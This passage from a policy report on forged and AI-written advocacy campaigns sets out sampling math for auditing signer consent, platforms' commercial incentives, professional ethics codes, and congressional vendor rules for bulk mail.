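If 10 percent of the letters are forged, contacting 29 randomly chosen signers gives a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one person whose letter was forged, because the chance that all 29 are genuine is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 percent. If 1 percent are forged, it takes 299 signers. The size of the campaign hardly matters, so 29 signers are about as good a check on 500,000 letters as on 5,000.

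The formula counts only people who answer, so the auditor has to contact more people if some don't. The lowest response rate in the table is from the Los Angeles air district, which got replies from five of 172 people.

| Share forged | Answers needed | Contacts if 50% answer | If 10% answer | If 2.9% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 | 1,030 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 | 2,060 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | 10,300 |

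By this standard, the air district's 172 contacts were far too few to rule out even a large forgery, but the three resulting denials were a reason to keep looking.

Only people whose names were forged can reveal a forgery, so the number of contacts needed depends on their response rate, which the table assumes is the same as everyone else's. If the vendor stole real people's names and a fifth of those people answer, 149 contacts are enough to detect a 10 percent forgery rate. If the vendor made the people up, no number of contacts is enough, because none of them will answer.

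Auditors can still learn from people who don't respond by comparing response rates between groups. If half of the people who wrote to the agency on their own answer its call, but only 3 percent of a campaign's signers do, the gap needs an explanation. Disconnected numbers and nonexistent addresses are even stronger evidence of a problem. Spending half an hour trying to reach each of 59 signers by text, phone and post would cost about $740 at $25 an hour, and an agency would learn more from it than from sending a single email to a thousand signers.

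Denials can also make an honest campaign look fraudulent, because some real signers forget that they signed. If 2 percent forget, an honest campaign has a 44 percent chance of at least one denial among 29 answers. Among 299 answers, it would have about six denials, while a campaign with 1 percent of its signatures forged would have about nine, and an auditor couldn't reliably tell the two apart from phone calls alone. The auditor should therefore check the consent record after a denial, since it can show whether the person typed anything.

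If a platform bought names from several suppliers, the auditor should sample each supplier separately. In the net neutrality case, some lead generators invented nearly everything they delivered, and an overall sample would have revealed the fraud but not who was responsible. The auditor should also send signers the letter itself and ask whether anything in it is wrong. Otherwise the audit will miss letters that attribute an invented hardship to a real person.

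### Why platforms hold back

Advocacy platforms compete on how many people finish the form. In Campaigns & Elections' *Picking the Right Platform for Your Digital Advocacy Efforts*, CiviClick has promoted AI-written email as a way to raise conversion rates. Legisletter advertises that members can send a letter without creating an account.

Nobody seems to have published how many people would drop out because of each safeguard. If naming the sponsor, asking for a position, confirming the personal statements and answering a confirmation message each made a tenth of the remaining people give up, about 66 percent would finish, and a campaign that expected 20,000 letters would get about 13,100. Making up the difference would add about $30,000 to the roughly $57,000 it costs to find 20,000 signers. Naming an unpopular sponsor could make far more than a tenth give up, which is why some sponsors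 hide their involvement.

A vendor that guarantees a result, as Matt Klink says CiviClick did in Los Angeles, bears the loss if it falls short. Platforms should therefore stop promising a set number of letters.

Platforms already have some commercial reason to get consent. CiviClick's *Message Testing for Advocacy* (2025) warns clients that email providers and phone networks scrutinise senders whose permission is unclear, and a platform can't sell texts that don't get delivered. This pressure protects people from unwanted messages, but it doesn't help officials, who can't tell from a letter whether anyone read it before it was sent.

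Contract terms from model developers would help because they would also bind competing platforms, although a platform could avoid them by switching to an open-weight model. Legal liability would be harder to avoid. The New York settlements required only the firms that signed them to get express consent. A law that required this of every vendor, and made clients liable too, would give clients a reason to ask for the consent records before paying.

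### Professional codes

The professional bodies closest to this work mostly offer guidance and training rather than rules. The Public Affairs Council, an American association for people who manage companies' dealings with government, put principles for using AI first on the agenda of an October 2025 workshop (Public Affairs Council, *Artificial Intelligence for Public Affairs*, 2025). Its March 2026 workshop on AI for advocacy stressed human judgment. In slides on the Council's website, Panetta (2025), a partner at the consultancy Beekeeper Group, lists "Letters to Decision Makers" among the things that AI can produce for a campaign. None of this requires members to get signers' consent.

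Public relations bodies have gone further in their written standards. The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) applied its existing code of ethics to generative AI in guidance from November 2023 (Schuman 2023, *Guidelines for AI Use*). The code already lists letter-writing campaigns to legislators for undisclosed interest groups, which are astroturfing, as an example of improper conduct. PRSA does not actively enforce the code, though it can expel members whom a court or government agency has punished. The PR Council, which represents agencies, has non-binding guidelines that call for transparency and accuracy, according to PR Daily's *Behind the scenes on the PR Council's Guidelines on Generative AI*.

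An industry association's code of conduct can change what a large consultancy is willing to do, because its clients and staff care about its reputation, but the code doesn't bind a software company that never joined. To influence advocacy platforms, an association would have to admit them as members, publish the results of audits like the one above, and expel those that fail.

### What officials could offer

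Officials can reward a platform more than anyone else can, because the weight they give its letters determines what its product is worth. In the example with four safeguards, the client breaks even if officials give each verified letter about one and a half times the weight of an unverified one. Vendors' own advertising implies that breaking even is easy. Legisletter cites research from the Congressional Management Foundation in which fewer than 50 personalised messages could sway an undecided member in 70 percent of congressional offices. If that is right, losing a third of 20,000 letters should hardly matter.

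Officials currently give more weight to letters that look personal, but language models can write such letters. An agency could instead report one total for letters from platforms that had passed an audit and another for letters from other platforms, while still answering every significant argument in either group. It should count letters from people who write on their own separately, so that nobody needs a platform's approval to be heard.

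Takemura reports that the Los Angeles air district is considering a secure comment portal, and Planning Magazine reports that it may require human verification for every submission. Verification would stop scripted submissions, but it would not reveal who paid for a letter or who supplied its reasons.

The Senate has stricter rules for vendors than the House. The U.S. Senate's *Terms of Service for Senate Communicating with Congress Access for Vendors* prohibit vendors from submitting a name or email address without the address owner's authorisation. Vendors also need written approval to subcontract, a rule that would have hindered the long chain of firms behind the net neutrality comments. The Senate can withdraw access at any time, with or without cause. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Communicating With Congress Level of Service Standards (Advocacy Vendors)* (2015) require a good-faith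 effort to get constituents' details right and avoid duplicates, but do not mention consent or AI.

The Senate's terms cover only Senate offices and include no procedure for checking consent, so a forger might keep its access for years. A state legislature or an air district could adopt the same conditions for any vendor that wants to deliver mail in bulk, and add a random audit and a field for the sponsor's name. A platform that lost access would have little to sell to clients with business before that body.
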